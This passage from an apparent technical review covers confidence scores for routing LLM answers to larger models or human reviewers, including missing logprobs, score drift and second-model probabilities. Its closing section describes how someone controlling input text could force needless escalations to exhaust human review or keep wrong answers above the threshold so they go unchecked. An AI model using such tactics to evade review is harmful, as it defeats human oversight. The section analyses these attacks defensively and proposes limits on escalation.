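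A very low score from the small model can also be a reason to skip the large one. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so such a score suggests that both would fail. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) therefore lets the small model abstain without consulting the large one. On average, early abstention raised the abstention rate by 4.1%, while costs fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%. If a person answers the abstained questions, the net saving depends on the price of that person's time, since even a small rise in reviews can cost more than the computing it saves.

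Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built a three-stage system and tested it on school science and medical questions. They asked a model whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as their score, instead of the product or minimum of the token probabilities. They rescaled this score with a version of Platt scaling, fitted on 100 examples, that also estimates how uncertain the rescaled probability is. The system sends a question to the large model if the probability is low, and to a person if the uncertainty about that probability is high.

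That last rule is questionable because the system can return a large-model answer with only an estimated 50% chance of being right, provided the uncertainty in that estimate is low. Fanconi and van der Schaar set the penalty for calling a person at a tenth of the penalty for an error. Ignoring computing costs, the cost rule therefore implies that any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong should go to a person.

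A Llama model with 1 billion parameters couldn't usefully check its own answers. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model checked them instead, the cascade gained more than twice as much accuracy per unit of extra cost on easy science questions as using only the large model would have. It gained 38% more on harder science questions and almost no more on the two medical sets.

The system also adjusts its thresholds as it runs, using the person's answers as labels. Over 1,000 questions, its combined penalty for errors, cost and escalations was lower than that of either model paired with a person on three of the four question sets. The exception was MedQA, a set of medical board exam questions. The person's labels cover only escalated questions, so they miss wrong answers that the system returned with high confidence. To find those, a person also has to check a random sample of the returned answers.

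## Missing probabilities, changing conditions and manipulation

A tuned threshold works only while the model returns token probabilities and a given score still reflects the same answer quality. As of late 2026, several leading models return no token probabilities in normal use. When a model does return them, a new version or a reworded prompt can shift the scores without changing the quality of the answers.

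### Which models return token probabilities

OpenAI's current models return token probabilities only with reasoning switched off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for log probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, so they return no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, though Terra reasons by default.

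Developers can use Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that this setup ignores requests for logprobs and always returns the logprobs field empty.

Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's cloud service in July 2025. Later, a developer posting as J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that those two models no longer returned them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. According to a reply on Google's forum, this is intended behaviour for all 3.X models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, and this one doesn't cover Gemini 4.

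DeepSeek returns token probabilities even when its models reason. According to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the response lists them separately for the reasoning and the answer. If a generated token wasn't among the 20 most probable, the API reports a logprob of −9999 instead of its real value. One such token makes the product and the minimum zero, and in a 100-token answer it makes the geometric mean practically zero too. A token outside the top 20 has a probability of at most 1/21, or about 0.048, so replacing −9999 with the logarithm of that limit is crude but much safer.

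Companies that host open models are another source of token probabilities. Together AI's *Log probabilities* gives an escalation example in which a small Qwen model sorts emails with its reasoning turned off.

A cascade can work even if some of its models don't return probabilities, because only a model whose answers may be escalated needs a score. For example, a cascade can start with GPT-6 Luna and end with GPT-6 Astra, in which case Astra's probabilities aren't needed. This setup requires running Luna without reasoning, which may make it less accurate on harder questions.

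### When the field comes back empty

An API can leave out logprobs without returning an error. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that one form of the request succeeded on four OpenAI models but returned no logprobs from any of them. In the post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer got an empty logprobs list whenever the answer had to follow a fixed data format.

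An empty list of token probabilities is dangerous because the product of no numbers is 1. Software that adds up the logprobs gets zero, exponentiates it and records complete confidence. Averaging them divides zero by zero, which in many programs gives "not a number". Any ordering comparison with that value is false, so a rule that escalates when $s < t$ returns the answer instead of escalating it. Taking the minimum of an empty list raises an error in Python, but in JavaScript it gives infinity, which passes every threshold.

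The blog post *The Logprobs Field Your Provider Removed That Broke Your Confidence Router Silently* describes a company whose software treated missing logprobs as low confidence. During a brief outage, the software escalated everything, which quadrupled the company's spending. The team then changed it to treat missing logprobs as high confidence. A year later, the provider removed logprobs from the company's price plan, and the system escalated nothing for six weeks. Costs fell, but hard questions got worse answers. The post doesn't name the company, so it serves only as an illustration.

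A system should therefore record a missing score as missing. It can check that the list has the expected number of tokens before calculating anything, and return an answer only if a valid score is at least $t$. If a retry also fails, it can use another kind of evidence or escalate up to a spending limit. Escalating everything is safe but expensive. In the earlier example, where the second model costs twenty times as much as the first, the average cost per question would rise from 6 units to 21. An alarm on the escalation rate would have detected both failures in the blog post.

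Sometimes changing the request format makes missing token probabilities available. Bouchard and Chauhan had their agents write each action as ordinary text, instead of using the providers' tool-calling features, to get the action's token probabilities from all five models. In a check with GPT-4o-mini on retail tasks, success did not differ significantly between the two formats.

They also measured alternatives that can work without token probabilities. For each model and set of tasks, they took the best AUROC within each family of scores, then averaged these by family. The average was 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for the model's assessment of its own work, and 0.71 for agreement between the actions of repeated runs. Picking the best variant after seeing the results inflates the averages for every family, and measuring agreement required running each task three more times.

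### Probabilities from a second model

Another fallback is to give the question and the finished answer to an open model and record the probability it assigns to each token. This takes only one pass over the text because the open model doesn't generate anything.

*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) tested a second model's probabilities as confidence scores for answers from GPT-4 and Claude, which returned no probabilities of their own. It ranked the answers to 12 question-answering datasets by confidence and measured the accuracy of the most confident ones, averaged over every fraction kept. GPT-4's stated confidence gave 80.5%, about 7% above a random order. Probabilities from another, often weaker, model did better on 9 of the 12 datasets, and combining them with the stated confidence gave 84.6%.

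Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, applied the idea to agents that call software tools. The second model, usually the open Qwen3-32B, read the request, the descriptions of the tools and the proposed call. One of their scores used the probabilities of only the argument values, such as an amount or an account number. Another corrected for values that are likely whatever the user asked:

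$$\ln p(\text{value} \mid \text{everything}) - \ln p(\text{value} \mid \text{everything except the request}).$$

Suppose "USD" has a probability of 0.95 with the request and 0.90 without it. The difference in natural log probability is only 0.05, so the request adds little support for the value. For an account number with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.001, the difference is 6.8, because the model is very unlikely to produce that number without the request.

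On a set of single tool calls, the corrected score had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 for three agents, 0.07 to 0.28 higher than that of their stated confidence. It also did well on two closed models that repeated the same call in 94% to 96% of new samples. Agreement between five samples had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62 for those models, because their samples rarely differed. For agents whose calls varied more, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81, and the second model didn't clearly beat it.

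The same study reports a higher AUROC, 0.825, on hard programming problems when a large open model judged whether each program was correct and the probability of its "yes" was used as the score. The agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.598 on the same 139 programs. Part of such gains seems to come from reading a probability instead of asking the model to state its confidence. When Zhao and colleagues took both from the same Qwen model, the probability of its verdict had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.18 higher than its stated confidence on five of six datasets.

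Second-model probabilities work less well for whole tasks than for single argument values. In tests by King and colleagues on long agent tasks, the geometric mean of the second model's token probabilities for the final action was little better than chance at ranking successes above failures. An argument value is short and mostly fixed by the request, but a long task leaves many reasonable ways to proceed that the second model would not have chosen.

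The minimum is the riskiest score to compute from a second model's probabilities, as the experiment in which LLaMA scored GPT-3's text showed. Ramachandran and Sarawagi also used second models, on database queries, and found that the product was the best of the four scores. For short, tightly constrained output, the product or a score restricted to the important values is a better choice than the minimum.

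### Changes that move the scores

The simplest change in conditions is a change in answer length. If a new prompt doubles answers from 50 to 100 tokens and every token has a probability of 0.99, the product falls from 0.61 to 0.37, while the geometric mean and the minimum both stay at 0.99. A cascade that escalates answers when the product is below 0.5 would go from escalating none of these answers to escalating all of them.

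The extra text usually contains one or two tokens with lower probabilities. If one of the 50 new tokens has a probability of 0.80, the minimum drops to 0.80 and the product to 0.30, but the geometric mean drops only to 0.988.

Answer length can change even if the prompt stays the same. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes GPT-5.6 as more concise by default than GPT-5.5, and developers can also set the level of detail to low, medium or high. Shorter answers raise the product, so the same threshold would let more wrong answers through.

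Sampling temperature controls how often the model picks a less probable token. If the best token has a probability of 0.99 and a harmless alternative has 0.01 at each of 100 positions, the chance of picking at least one alternative is 63% at a temperature of 1 and 1% at 0.5. If the reported probabilities don't include the temperature adjustment, one such pick divides both the product and the minimum by 99 and lowers the geometric mean from 0.99 to 0.95. A second pick divides the product by 99 again but doesn't change the minimum. The product therefore falls further than the minimum at high temperatures, where repeated picks are more likely.

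Many systems also truncate the distribution before sampling. One common method keeps the most probable tokens until they add up to, say, 0.95, discards the rest and rescales what remains to add up to 1. It matters a great deal whether the interface reports probabilities from before or after this step. These are the scores for answers B and C from the first section, assuming that the tokens kept alongside C's weak one add up with it to exactly 0.95:

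| Answer | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, before truncation | 0.089 | 0.980 | 0.98 |
| B, after truncation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C, before truncation | 0.166 | 0.970 | 0.30 |
| C, after truncation | 0.32 | 0.981 | 0.32 |

The product changes most because truncation turns every 0.98 or 0.99 into 1. The product's ranking also reverses, so C now goes to the stronger model before B. This is an improvement if B's probabilities were slightly below 1 only because the same answer could be worded differently, but if B is a long serial number copied from a poor scan, truncation has removed the evidence that it may be wrong.

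vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, by default reports probabilities from before temperature and truncation, and a setting switches to the values afterwards. This default arrived with a redesign of the program's engine, so an upgrade could change the scores of a system that had kept the same model and prompts. An operator can test any interface by sending one prompt at two temperatures and comparing the probabilities listed for the first token.

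A new tokenizer affects the minimum more than the product or the geometric mean. Cutting words into more pieces can raise the minimum while the product stays the same, as in the earlier example of a split surname. Spreading the same product over more tokens also raises the geometric mean, but usually only a little. A new tokenizer normally comes with a new model, whose probabilities differ for other reasons too. Together AI warns that a confidence of 0.7 from one model family isn't equivalent to 0.7 from another.

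Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, often makes it more confident than its accuracy justifies, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for many instruction-tuned models. As a simple illustration, suppose every logprob shrinks to a third of its size, which replaces each probability with its cube root. For answer C, the product rises from 0.17 to 0.55, the minimum from 0.30 to 0.67 and the geometric mean from 0.97 to 0.99. Under this change, the product always rises by the largest factor and the geometric mean by the smallest, because the product is the lowest of the three scores and the geometric mean the highest.

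Such a uniform change doesn't affect how each score ranks the answers, so a new threshold would fully correct for it. Real post-training affects some tokens more than others and can also change the ranking. The operator has to refit the threshold after any of these changes, and running a fixed set of questions every day would show when that is necessary.

### Deliberate manipulation

The input to a deployed model often includes text from strangers, such as a customer's message or a web page to summarise. Someone who controls that text may want to run up the operator's bill by forcing escalations, or to keep a wrong answer's score above the threshold so that nobody checks it.

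If the earlier tokens keep their probabilities, adding text to an answer can't raise the product or the minimum. It can lower the product by making the answer longer, and the minimum by introducing a single improbable token. Needless escalation is therefore easier to cause with these two scores than with the geometric mean. However, predictable text can raise the geometric mean and offset a doubtful token's low probability, so this score is the easiest of the three to keep above a threshold. A score based on the first answer token doesn't depend on later text, but it relies on a single position.

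Forced escalation does more harm when people review the escalated answers. Suppose a team can review 250 of every 1,000 answers, which is just enough when a quarter of them look doubtful. If one user sends a tenth of the questions and forces them all to be escalated, they take up 100 reviews. That leaves 150 reviews for the 225 doubtful answers to other users, so a third of those go unchecked. Limiting escalations per user would prevent most of this harm.

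Wrong answers with high scores are harder to detect and correct. A model that repeats a false statement from a document may give every token a probability near 1, in which case no summary of those probabilities can reveal the error. A second model that reads the same document can be misled in the same way. The correction for the request doesn't help if the false value came from the request itself.

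The text a model reads can change its confidence even when nobody intends it to. Bouchard and Chauhan cite work by Xuan and colleagues (2026), who found that tools for gathering evidence made agents overconfident, while tools for checking results could reduce that overconfidence. The cascade experiments by Gupta and colleagues and by Bouchard used ordinary benchmark questions, so their results don't show how well any of the scores would work if someone tried to manipulate them.
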